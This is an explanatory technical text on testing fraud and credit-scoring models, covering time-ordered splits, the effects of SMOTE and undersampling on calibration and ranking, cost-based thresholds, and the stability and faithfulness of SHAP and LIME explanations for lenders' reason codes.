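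A random split between training and test data makes a fraud model look better than it is. Thieves often use a stolen card several times, so some of those payments end up in the training data and others in the test data, and the model can score well by recognising the card or the thief's method. The model also learns from frauds that happened after the ones it is supposed to predict, which it can't do in practice. Fraudsters also change their methods when a model starts to catch them.

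A time-ordered split avoids this by training on earlier payments and testing on later ones. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a study of fraudulent bank account applications, used six months of data for training and the next two for testing. Fraud labels often arrive weeks late, so a realistic test should also exclude from the training data any label the firm would not yet have had when it trained the model.

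Public data often make it difficult to test how a fraud model's performance changes over time. The 2013 card data cover only two days. *Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications* (2022) brings together nine public datasets and assigns random timestamps to those that had none, so splitting those datasets by time is the same as splitting them at random. Imani and colleagues also split the card data at random and removed the time of each payment, so their results apply to fraudsters who don't adapt.

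Time-ordered tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the period tested. In the nine weeks of payments in *SR-Fraud*, the eighth week had 235 frauds, while the others had between 38 and 103 each. The eighth week contains 29% of all the frauds, so a model that happened to be good at catching that week's frauds would do well overall.

In the same data, the 813 fraudulent payments came from only 353 accounts or other entities. Payments from the same source tend to be caught or missed together, so they provide less evidence than 813 independent frauds would. The Hanley-McNeil formula and an ordinary bootstrap treat every payment as independent, so they would give too narrow a confidence interval for the AUC. A bootstrap that draws whole accounts at random, instead of single payments, gives a more realistic interval.

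## Does rebalancing the training data help?

When defaults or frauds are rare, researchers often resample the training data so that these cases make up a larger share of it, usually half. This seldom helps a strong model rank cases better, and it makes the predicted probabilities too high unless someone corrects them. It mainly makes the model flag more cases, which lowering the threshold also does. Resampling still helps some weaker models and makes very large datasets manageable. However, some of the near-perfect fraud detection results published for it come from a mistake in testing.

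### How the methods work

In the first section's example, 670 of 10,000 borrowers default. Random undersampling keeps all the defaulters and discards good borrowers until only 670 remain. Random oversampling keeps everyone and copies defaulters until there are 9,330 of them. Class weights leave the data unchanged but make each defaulter count as much as about 14 good borrowers when the algorithm adds up its errors.

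SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, invents new defaulters. It takes a real defaulter, picks one of the five most similar defaulters at random, and places a new case somewhere on the line between the two:

new case = defaulter + λ × (neighbour − defaulter), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

Suppose the defaulter is 30 and uses 40% of her card limits, and the neighbour is 38 and uses 80%. If λ is 0.25, the artificial defaulter is 32 and uses 50%. A variant called ADASYN creates more artificial defaulters near real ones who are surrounded by good borrowers.

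All these methods are meant to stop a model from ignoring the rare outcome. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated data in which 1% of cases were positive. With a threshold of 50%, the typical logistic regression caught none of them. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, note that missing a rare case is often much worse than raising a false alarm. Both points are reasons not to use 50% as the threshold, but neither shows that the model is wrong. A payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent is probably genuine, so a well-calibrated model should score it below 50%.

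### What undersampling does to probabilities

Suppose a payment firm keeps all its frauds and a fraction *b* of its genuine payments. Among payments of any given kind, the odds of fraud are now 1 ÷ *b* times as high as before. If a model trained on these data gives a payment a probability *q*, the true odds are *b* × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), which in terms of probability means:

true probability = *bq* ÷ (*bq* − *q* + 1)

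If the firm kept only 1% of its genuine payments for training, a model output of 0.50 corresponds to a true fraud probability of about 0.0099. Liu (2026) reports in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that the team behind the 2013 card data derived this correction in 2015.

In a logistic regression, the correction adds ln *b* to the intercept (−4.6 when *b* is 0.01). The other coefficients stay the same apart from noise. A scorecard built on undersampled data can therefore rank applicants as well as before while all its PDs are wrong. If a lender balances the 10,000 borrowers, *b* is 0.072, and every score is 76 points too low on the earlier scale. An applicant with a true PD of 2% gets a PD of 22%. The lender in the first section, which breaks even at a PD of about 12%, would refuse everyone whose true PD was above 1%.

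Copying positives or giving them more weight shifts the odds in the same way. The formula predicts a shift of −4.6 in the log odds when 1% of cases are positive, −2.2 at 10% and −0.85 at 30%. In their simulations, Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found median shifts of at least 4.5, 2.1 and 0.7 in magnitude, with both SMOTE and random resampling.

Rebalancing has less predictable effects on tree-based models. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets, including German Credit, and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

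| Treatment of the training data | Average gap, five datasets | Average gap, German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.096 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.100 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.181 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.026 |

In principle, oversampling shifts the odds as much as undersampling, but here it did much less damage, probably because deep trees can isolate the added positives in small leaves, so predictions for most other cases hardly move. That would also help explain why the correction formula didn't work on the SMOTE models, where the gap rose from 0.090 to 0.096 for gradient boosting. Another reason, Liu suggests, is that SMOTE changes where the positives lie as well as how many there are.

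The last row is recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the model's scores to real outcomes in data held back from training. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) shows that the method may be suitable after undersampling if it would also have worked on a model trained on all the data, but that nobody should assume it is suitable.

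### Setting the threshold from costs

A team that knows the costs of its errors can calculate the threshold directly. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed fraud. Flagging the payment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

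If a review costs $5 and a missed fraud costs $200, the threshold is 5 ÷ 205, or 2.4%. At that threshold, the team accepts 40 false alarms for each fraud it catches. (This assumes that a correct alert costs nothing. If reviewing a real fraud also costs $5, the threshold is 2.5%.) The same formula gives the lender's break-even PD of 12%.

Balancing the data and then flagging everything above 50% also sets a threshold, but unintentionally. An output of 50% from a balanced model corresponds to a true probability equal to the base rate. On the 2013 card data, the team would flag every payment with a fraud probability above 0.17%, which makes sense only if a missed fraud costs about 580 times as much as a false alarm, or nearly $2,900 when a review costs $5. To apply the 2.4% threshold, the team would have to raise the balanced model's cut-off to about 94%. Imani and colleagues' oversampled models,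 described in the previous section, produced so many false alarms for the same reason.

Moving the threshold often produces the same result as resampling. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on 3,369 patients with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. At a 50% threshold, a logistic regression on the original data caught 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Resampling and lowering the threshold to 19% each raised the share caught to 69–75% and reduced the share cleared to 74–78%. The AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 throughout.

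A threshold is also easier to change. If reviews become more expensive, the team can recalculate it without retraining the model, provided that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where investigators check the *k* riskiest payments, resampling can help only if it improves the ranking, because raising every score by a similar amount does not change which payments they check.

### Does it improve the ranking?

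In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) tested four kinds of SMOTE and random copying on 73 datasets with seven types of model. They chose the settings using validation data and repeated every experiment seven times. The table shows averages across the datasets for four of the models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Model | AUC, original data | AUC, SMOTE | F1, original data, 50% threshold | F1, SMOTE, 50% threshold | F1, original data, tuned threshold |
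|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

SMOTE helped the simple neural network a lot, but even with SMOTE the network was much worse than CatBoost without it. For the two boosted models, nearly all of SMOTE's apparent gain in F1 disappears once the model trained on the original data has a sensible threshold.

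This helps to explain why older studies found more benefit from rebalancing. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 comparison of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. That comparison included no boosted models or tuned thresholds. Elor and Averbuch-Elor add that its settings were chosen on the test data, which favours methods with more settings to try.

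Intharah and colleagues also compared training with SMOTE to training on the original data, using six types of model on 106 datasets. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the 636 combinations on the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly. It did better in only 49.7% by AUC and 34.3% by AUPRC, and it made the probabilities less accurate in 470 combinations. The G-mean favours resampling because it rises with almost any move towards a balanced threshold and doesn't take precision into account. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold beat SMOTE even on the G-mean, by about 0.04.

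Newer models do not seem to need SMOTE either. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. In Intharah and colleagues' tests, SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the threshold worked best for an earlier version of TabPFN, while oversampling was worse than doing nothing.

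Recent evidence from credit scoring is weaker. Chia (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained XGBoost on the Give Me Some Credit data and reports that doubling the number of defaulters with ADASYN raised the AUC from about 0.673 to 0.678. Quadrupling them lowered it slightly. The gain is statistically significant by itself (*p* = 0.017), but it was the best of nine attempts on a single data split, so it could easily be luck. The model already used class weights, and it left out card use and late payments, which lowered the refused applicant's score the most in the scorecard example.

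Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, found that a random forest did best on the 2013 card data without correction, with an F1 of 0.861. SMOTE lowered this by 0.023 and the F1 of a logistic regression by 0.092. But when Musayev repeated the test on 45 other tasks, SMOTE produced an average gain of 0.076. Musayev concluded that results from one dataset don't carry over to others.

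The warning is fair, but the figure overstates what SMOTE contributed. Musayev compared SMOTE plus a tuned threshold with the original data at a 50% threshold. Tuning the threshold alone gained 0.059, so SMOTE added only about 0.017 on average, and the median gain was the same with or without it. Also, 30 of the tasks used computer-generated data and ten involved recognising handwritten digits, so those tasks are weak evidence about borrowers.

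### Resampling before the split

Researchers should resample only the training data, after separating it from the test data. If they apply SMOTE to the whole dataset first, each synthetic fraud in the test set lies between two real frauds, and the model has probably trained on at least one of them. It has also trained on hundreds of other synthetic frauds nearby. To balance the 2013 card data, SMOTE has to add 283,823 frauds to the 492 real ones. A random quarter set aside for testing would then contain about 71,000 frauds, only about 123 of them real.

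Hayat and Magnier (2025) deliberately made this mistake in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*. A network with no hidden layer, essentially a logistic regression, reached a recall of 94% and a precision of 97.6%. Its F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for a logistic regression in Musayev's test without leakage. With 16 hidden neurons, recall rose to 99.9% and precision to 99.2%.

The invented frauds leak information, and half of the test set is fraud, which inflates precision even without a leak. The simplest network's results imply a false positive rate of 2.3%. At the real fraud rate, the formula from the previous section gives a precision of 6.5%, even if the network's reported recall is accurate. Hayat and Magnier attribute the high scores to leakage, but a model this simple can't memorise individual frauds, so the balanced test set probably explains most of its precision. The larger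 network's near-perfect recall looks more like a result of leakage.

Researchers often make the mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Hayat and Magnier list several card fraud papers that appear to have done this, including one that reports a recall of 100%. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 110 applications of SMOTE and similar methods from many fields. In 46 of them, the researchers had resampled before splitting, and in another 23 they did not say whether they had. Adjusting for publication dates, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications make this error, with a 95% range of 26% to 48%. Only nine of the 110 compared resampling with class weights or a tuned threshold.

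Class weights avoid the leak because they create no new cases. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset on telephone customers who cancel, replaced SMOTE with class weights but kept the faulty order of steps, and the inflation disappeared. Undersampling the whole dataset creates no new cases either, but it leaves the test set with too high a share of frauds.

### When resampling is worth doing

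The clearest reason to undersample is to save computing time. Suppose a firm has 100 million payments, including 15,000 frauds. If it keeps every fraud and 1% of the genuine payments, it can train on about a million cases and still have 67 genuine payments for each fraud. By the earlier formula for the uncertainty of a weight of evidence, the variance for a typical bin rises by only 1.5%. Cutting the genuine payments to 15,000 would double the variance. The firm can therefore discard most of its genuine payments and correct the probabilities afterwards, but it has little reason to cut to an even split.

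Some models perform poorly without rebalancing. In Musayev's test on the card data, gradient boosting with ordinary settings had an AUC of only 0.791 and an F1 of 0.589. Tuning the threshold raised the F1 by 0.057 but couldn't improve the model's poor ranking. With SMOTE and a tuned threshold, the AUC was 0.972 and the F1 0.842. But the random forest had an AUC of 0.973 with no resampling, and Kabane (2024), in *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, found that XGBoost could detect fraud well without resampling before the split. It therefore makes sense to try another model or other settings before resampling.

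Synthetic cases contain no information beyond the real ones, so having very few positives is a weaker reason to add them than it seems. In *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, Sakho and colleagues (2024) found that leaving the data alone was competitive on most of their datasets. According to Intharah and colleagues, one of Sakho's modified versions of SMOTE showed promise when the data were made more imbalanced. Undersampling is dangerous when positives are very few. One of Liu's datasets had only 34, so balancing it left about 50 training cases, and the average gap between predictions and outcomes rose from 0.008 to 0.395.

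Tuning a threshold is also unreliable with few positives. Musayev found that its benefit peaked between 15 and 40 negatives per positive and was less than half as large beyond 100, plausibly because the validation data contained too few positives. Calculating the threshold from the costs of errors avoids that problem, though checking the model's calibration still requires positives. If the threshold is fixed at 50%, Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend copying positives for strong models rather than using SMOTE, which did no better.

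### What invented applicants do to a scorecard

Undersampling good borrowers does little harm to the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. The weight of evidence for a category compares the share of all good borrowers who fall in it with the share of all defaulters who do, so discarding good borrowers at random leaves it unchanged on average. Undersampling also shifts the model's intercept, but the shift is the same for every applicant and cancels out when the lender subtracts one applicant's points from another's. The same is true of an EBM, apart from noise.

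SMOTE can change a model's bins and curves. It can create an artificial defaulter with one late payment from a real defaulter with none and another with two, which puts a larger share of defaulters in the middle bin. Few artificial cases lie near the ends of an input's range, so an EBM's curve may understate the risk of borrowers with very high card use.

Many invented applicants also couldn't exist. A λ of 0.25 between one late payment and two gives 1.25 late payments, which fits no bin. Chia had to round such inputs to whole numbers. There is no halfway point between employed and self-employed, so Sakho and colleagues left out categories. Interpolation can also make inputs inconsistent with each other. Suppose one defaulter owes $1,000 on a $10,000 limit and another owes $4,500 on a $5,000 limit. An applicant halfway between them owes $2,750 on a $7,500 limit, which is 37%, but SMOTE records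 card use of 50%, the average of 10% and 90%.

Oversampling also hides how little evidence supports some points. The earlier low-risk bin of 500 borrowers had five defaulters and a standard error of 0.45. After balancing, the same bin has about 70 defaulters and the formula gives a standard error of 0.13, even though the lender has no new data. A rule that requires a minimum number of defaulters per bin would no longer screen out bins with too few real defaulters. Analysts should therefore set the bins and calculate the standard errors using only real borrowers.

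The same applies to the average applicant whom the lender uses as a reference when giving reasons. In a balanced dataset, half the applicants are defaulters. With the late-payment points from the scorecard section, an applicant with one late payment loses 32 points against the real average but only 24 against the balanced one. Point losses shrink most for inputs that sharply separate defaulters from other applicants, so a late payment could drop down the list of reasons, or off it.

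Evidence on how much this matters in black-box models is limited. Liu compared SHAP's rankings of the inputs to a gradient boosting model on German Credit with and without SMOTE and found them almost the same (correlation 0.96). But bad risks are not rare in that dataset (30% of borrowers). The ranking also averages over many borrowers, so the leading reason for a particular applicant could still change. Intharah and colleagues cite a study of software defects in which rebalancing did change which inputs were important to the model.

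## Can post-hoc explanations be trusted when positives are rare?

In experiments, the explanations that SHAP and LIME give for a credit model's predictions change more with each retraining when the model learns from very few defaulters. A model trained on so few defaulters is itself unreliable, as a scorecard would be, so these results don't show that the explanation methods are at fault. At low default rates, there is much less evidence on whether the explanations describe the model correctly.

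### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP compares an applicant with a reference person. Suppose a black-box model gives the reference person, who has no late payments and low card use, a PD of 4%. A late payment alone would raise this to 10%, high card use alone to 8%, and both together to 20%. A refused applicant has both, so SHAP divides the gap of 16 percentage points between the late payment and the high card use.

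The late payment adds 6 points if card use is still low and 12 if it is already high. SHAP takes the average, 9. By the same calculation, high card use gets 7. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

φᵢ = sum, over every set *S* of the other inputs, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when those inputs have the applicant's values and the others have the reference person's. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orderings, so each gets a weight of one half.

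The contributions always add up to the gap. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, from 1,024 for ten inputs to about a million for twenty, so general-purpose software uses a random sample of orderings instead. This introduces some random error. TreeSHAP, a version for tree-based models, is much faster.

Most of these calculations use made-up records that combine some of the applicant's details with some of the reference person's. A model could easily be wrong about such combinations. Sudjianto and Burakov checked this against the true risks in their simulation. The model's typical error was 0.24 to 0.27 in log odds for the mixed records and 0.23 to 0.30 for the refused applicants themselves, so the mixing added little error. However, the model's training data included about 8,700 defaulters.

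### How LIME fits a simpler model

LIME assumes that even a complicated model is roughly linear near any one case, as *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020) explains. It therefore fits a linear regression to the model's outputs for invented applicants, giving more weight to those who most resemble the real applicant.

The example above has four possible combinations of late payments and card use. If the regression weights all four equally, it gives 9 points for the late payment and 7 for card use, the same as SHAP, but it predicts a PD of 18.5% for the applicant instead of 20%. If the weights fall off so fast that the reference person hardly counts, the line fits the other three combinations exactly and the coefficients become 12 and 10. They add up to 22 points, although the gap is only 16, and the line gives the reference person a PD of −2%.

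*Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* says an advantage of LIME is that the individual effects add up to the total. That is true of the line LIME fits, but not necessarily of the black box. LIME also generates its artificial applicants at random, so running it twice on the same prediction can give two different explanations, as Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*.

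### From contributions to reason codes

A lender can turn SHAP contributions into reason codes as it would the points lost on a scorecard, and the ranking again depends on the reference. SHAP software usually compares the applicant with many people, often from the training data, and averages the results. The table continues the example with three comparison groups. Everyone in them has low card use, but some have a late payment.

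| Comparison group | Late payment | High card use | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no late payments | 9.0 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| All applicants, 10% of whom have a late payment | 8.1 | 7.3 | 15.4 |
| People near the pass mark, 50% of whom have a late payment | 4.5 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The main reason is the late payment when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but card use when the comparison is with people near the pass mark. US law allows both comparisons, so a lender that leaves the software on its default setting has chosen between them, perhaps without noticing.

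*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) proposes choosing the comparison group to suit the applicant. In one example, it compares a loan applicant called Ruth with successful applicants with similar demographics. She asked for more money than they typically did, but the amount seemed to help her slightly. The length of the loan, about double the group's average, hurt her. If a shorter loan is no use to her, she can repeat the comparison with people who took longer ones. This is a sensible way to give advice, but a lender could use the same freedom to search for the comparison that produces the least awkward reason.

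How the inputs are grouped also affects the explanation. A dataset may record late payments in a dozen separate fields, while a notice would mention them once. Sudjianto and Burakov note that adding up the fields' SHAP values generally gives a different result from treating the fields as one input.

### Two experiments with fewer defaulters

In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) trained random forests and XGBoost on UK mortgage data from 2016 to 2020, varying how rare defaults were. They found that SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable as defaults became rarer. Ballegeer and colleagues, who built on this design, report that Chen and colleagues measured stability for 200 borrowers at a time and repeated this five times.

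Ballegeer and colleagues extended the test to four public credit datasets and added logistic regression and neural networks. They set aside 300 borrowers from each dataset and resampled the rest to eight default rates between 1% and 30%. At each rate, they drew 25 training samples, trained the model on each, and explained its predictions for the same 300 borrowers. They compared the 25 explanations for each borrower using two measures.

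The coefficient of variation measures how much the size of an input's contribution varies across the 25 runs. It is the standard deviation of the input's importance divided by its mean. If three runs gave a late payment an importance of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the coefficient would be 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17. The researchers average the coefficient over all the inputs.

Sequential rank agreement measures how much the order of the inputs varies between runs. If three runs rank card use second, third and fourth, the variance of its rank is 1. If they rank the late payment first, first and second, the variance is one third. The measure averages these variances over every input that reached the top ten in any run, which gives 0.67 for these two inputs. Despite the name, a higher value means less agreement.

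On both measures, explanations were generally less stable when defaults were rarer. The coefficient of variation rose mainly below a default rate of 5%, and the researchers identified 1% and 3% as the worst rates. In two of the four datasets, however, the instability of SHAP's rankings did not rise steadily as defaults became rarer.

Neither measure shows how often the reasons in a notice would change. The coefficient of variation counts every input equally, so an input that would never appear in a notice can look far less stable than the late payment because its importance moves between 0.01 and 0.03. The ranking measure is better in this respect, but a depth of ten includes all ten inputs of the Give Me Some Credit data, and a notice seldom has more than four reasons. A lender would want to know how often the top four change, and for which applicants.

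### Is the ratio to blame, or the shortage?

Ballegeer and colleagues kept the training sample the same size at every default rate, so that a smaller sample couldn't explain the results. As a result, lowering the default rate also reduced the number of defaulters. The counts below are estimates based on the sizes of the datasets.

| Dataset | Borrowers in each training sample | Defaulters at 30% | Defaulters at 5% | Defaulters at 1% |
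|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 25,300 | 7,590 | 1,265 | 253 |
| VUB | 10,400 | 3,110 | 519 | 104 |
| Home Equity | 3,760 | 1,130 | 188 | 38 |
| South German Credit | 700 | 210 | 35 | 7 |

Explanations of a model trained on only seven defaulters can be expected to vary, and the earlier formula for the uncertainty of a weight of evidence suggests that the small number of defaulters matters much more than their ratio to good borrowers. For a bin containing a fifth of the defaulters and a fifth of the good borrowers in the South German data, the standard error is 0.18 with 210 defaulters and 490 good borrowers. It rises to about 0.85 with seven defaulters and 693 good borrowers. If the lender instead kept all 210 defaulters and added 20,300 good borrowers, the default rate would also be 1%, but the standard error would fall slightly, to 0.16. The formula is for a scorecard, and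 boosted trees may react differently to a lopsided ratio, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having few defaulters.

The samples also differed in how much they overlapped. The researchers chose the sample size so that a 30% default rate would use every available defaulter. All 25 samples at that rate therefore contained the same defaulters, whereas each sample at 1% contained only one in thirty of them, mostly different each time. In the South German data, which started with 30% defaulters, the samples at the highest rate had to contain all 700 borrowers. The greater overlap would make explanations vary less at 30%. A lender that retrains its model every year keeps most of its old defaulters and adds some new ones, so its explanations would probably vary less than those at the 1% rate in this experiment.

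Neither a shortage of defaulters nor class imbalance alone accounts for how much the explanations varied on Give Me Some Credit. About 6.7% of its borrowers default. When the researchers raised that share to 25% or more, the coefficients of variation rose again, even though those samples had the most defaulters and the most balanced ratio. Resampling to an even split is therefore not a reliable way to stabilize explanations, regardless of its effect on the model.

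Dube and Verster (2024), in *Interpretability of the random forest model under class imbalance*, come closer to changing only the ratio. They copied the 1,059 frauds in a set of online transactions until frauds made up 5%, 10% and 15% of the data, up from 1%. The Shapley values shifted and generally became smaller as the data became more balanced, so the ratio affects an explanation even when the frauds are the same. But a shift between models trained on different mixtures does not show that explanations vary unpredictably within one mixture.

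Logistic regression, whose coefficients anyone can read, also became less stable in Ballegeer and colleagues' experiment, so the problem isn't confined to black boxes. With seven defaulters instead of 210, the uncertainty of a coefficient is roughly five times as large, and the reasons drawn from it must vary too. An interpretable model still has an advantage, because the lender can calculate a standard error for each row of a scorecard and see which points are based on very little data.

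None of these experiments used a base rate below 1%, so they provide little direct evidence about card fraud. If the small number of positives is the main cause of unstable explanations, a payment firm with 15,000 frauds among 100 million payments should get steadier explanations than a lender with 38 defaulters among 3,760 loans. This is plausible but needs testing.

### Models that learn from the size of the loan

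Ordinary credit models are trained as if missing a default on a €5,000 loan were as bad as missing one on a €50,000 loan. Cost-sensitive training weights each mistake by the money lost, which would be €3,750 and €37,500 if the lender lost 75% of each loan. Ballegeer and colleagues trained each of their four model types both ways, and SHAP's coefficients of variation were higher for the cost-sensitive versions at every default rate in all four datasets. The difference grew as defaults became rarer.

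They suggest that the costs obscure the relationship between the inputs and default, because the model now responds to how much people borrowed as well as to whether they repaid. Unequal weights also make a small sample effectively smaller. If one of seven defaulters borrowed ten times as much as each of the others, the seven provide about as much information as 2.4 defaulters with equal weights.

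The US duty to give reasons applies to the model that made the decision and doesn't limit how much the reasons may change after retraining. Ballegeer and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude in their conference slides that cost-sensitive models, in their current state, "will fail to meet the regulatory XAI [explainable AI] standards." Frequent changes in the reasons would still be hard to defend to a supervisor, and they would confuse an applicant who had followed the advice in last year's notice.

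The benefits of cost-sensitive training also look modest. It nearly doubled XGBoost's score on the cost measure that the training optimises, from 0.29 to 0.55. But the score for money saved by the resulting decisions rose only from 0.475 to 0.491, and differences between the models on that measure were not statistically significant. The predicted probabilities became worse than those from a model that gives everyone the average default rate.

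A lender can instead train an ordinary model and set a different threshold for each loan. This doesn't change the SHAP and LIME explanations, because they explain the score, not the threshold. But if an applicant's PD would have been low enough for a €5,000 loan but not for the €50,000 she asked for, the amount is a reason for the refusal, even if it contributed nothing to her PD. That reason won't appear in the SHAP explanation, so the lender has to watch for it.

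### Retraining the model and rerunning the method

Ballegeer and colleagues retrained the model in every run, so their figures combine changes in the model with random error in SHAP or LIME. A lender needs to separate the two because running SHAP or LIME for longer can reduce the random error, but stabilizing the model requires more data or a simpler design.

Visani and colleagues isolate the second kind of error by keeping the model fixed and repeating LIME. Their two indices measure whether LIME selects the same inputs each time and whether the coefficients agree. They tried both on credit risk data. Four of the five researchers were affiliated with CRIF, a credit information company, three of them exclusively.

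Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, instead kept the data fixed and trained XGBoost 100 times on the Taiwan card data, changing only the random seed. They ranked each model's inputs by total SHAP value. The models predicted almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month ranked second in 93. But ranks in the middle of the list varied widely. One input, whether the customer was using revolving credit in August, had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

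Lin and Wang summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and find a value of 0.98. This is less reassuring than it sounds because they had split the 23 original inputs into 79, and many of these are rare codes, such as a payment delay of exactly eight months, which reliably rank near the bottom. The ranking also covers all customers together, so an input in the middle of the list could still be the main reason for refusing a particular person. Finally, 22% of the customers defaulted, so this was not a hard test of whether the rankings agree when defaults are rare.

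The similar AUCs show that good predictions do not guarantee stable explanations. Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck reach the same conclusion from artificial and real credit data in *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*.

Studies differ on whether SHAP or LIME is more stable. Ballegeer and colleagues generally found lower coefficients of variation for LIME. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable, and so did *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which scored both with a new stability index. These studies use different measures and vary different things, so their results needn't conflict. LIME may also look more stable because the simple line it fits smooths over real changes in the model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, stability also depended on the model being explained, with LIME scoring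 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM on the German Credit data.

### An explanation can be stable and wrong

A method that attributed every refusal to low income would be perfectly stable but useless, because its explanations would not depend on what the model did. They would lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular case. Faithful explanations can also be unstable, because they have to differ when two retrained models weigh an applicant's record differently.

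Faithfulness is difficult to measure because the natural tests can contradict each other, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove for three common ones in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of the three are easy to apply to a refusal. Sufficiency measures how close the score stays to the original when the model receives only the stated reasons. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the model receives everything except those reasons.

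Suppose an applicant has a late payment, high card use and a short credit history, and the model gives her a PD of 40%. In this model, high card use raises the PD mainly when the credit history is short.

| Stated reason | PD with only this problem | PD with the other two problems |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 20% | 35% |
| High card use | 10% | 22% |

The late payment is the more faithful reason by sufficiency, because it alone brings the PD closer to 40%. Card use is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the PD by 18 points, compared with 5 for the late payment. The third test, infidelity, checks how accurately the contributions predict the change in the score when the inputs change, and its result can differ from both.

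Shanklin and colleagues argue that no test is correct in every setting and that the choice of test must be justified by the setting. They apply this to a procedure, proposed by a US bank, that selects the reasons for a notice by their average Shapley contribution. The rules and purposes of the notice support some of the procedure's choices but leave others open. For an applicant who wants to know what to fix, comprehensiveness seems the better guide, since she will probably fix one thing at a time and keep the rest of her record. By that test, this applicant should pay down her cards.

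In an additive model, such as a scorecard, SHAP gives the same answer as simple subtraction. When inputs interact, there is no single correct way to divide a prediction among them, and so no correct answer to compare SHAP with. Sudjianto and Burakov found that the reasons from their fitted model closely matched those from the true risk formula. This shows that the model had learned the right risks from plenty of defaulters, but it doesn't show whether Shapley values were the right way to describe those risks.

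A dishonest lender can also make explanations misleading on purpose. SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial applicants, which often look different from real ones. The lender could build a model that recognises the artificial applicants and makes acceptable decisions only on those. Ballegeer and colleagues cite a demonstration by Slack and others that hid discrimination against women from both methods.

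### Should lenders explain black boxes at all?

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* argues that post-hoc explanations should not be trusted. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it doesn't match, it is wrong about some people, and those people can't tell. The lender also has to check both the model and the explanation. Rudin adds that for data with meaningful inputs, a carefully built interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box. A later section examines this claim for credit.

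This argument is strong against LIME, which replaces the black box with a line that can predict a PD of −2%. It applies less directly to SHAP, because a Shapley value is calculated from the real model's outputs rather than from a second model of the borrower. The calculation is exact apart from sampling error, and anyone with the same model and reference can reproduce it. However, a Shapley value reduces a complicated pattern to one number per input. The applicant in the earlier example learns that card use added 7 points, but not that it would have added 4 without her late payment.

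Defenders of complex models make broader claims. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Ye and Chen (2025) argue that SHAP and LIME can explain more complex models as well as simpler ones. Zest AI (2025) dismisses "so-called 'interpretable' models" as something older firms in the industry promote. It also distinguishes its own technique from "problematic" post-hoc methods and reports an experiment that it says confirms the accuracy of the reasons its technique gives. Zest AI sells underwriting models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the firms it criticises.

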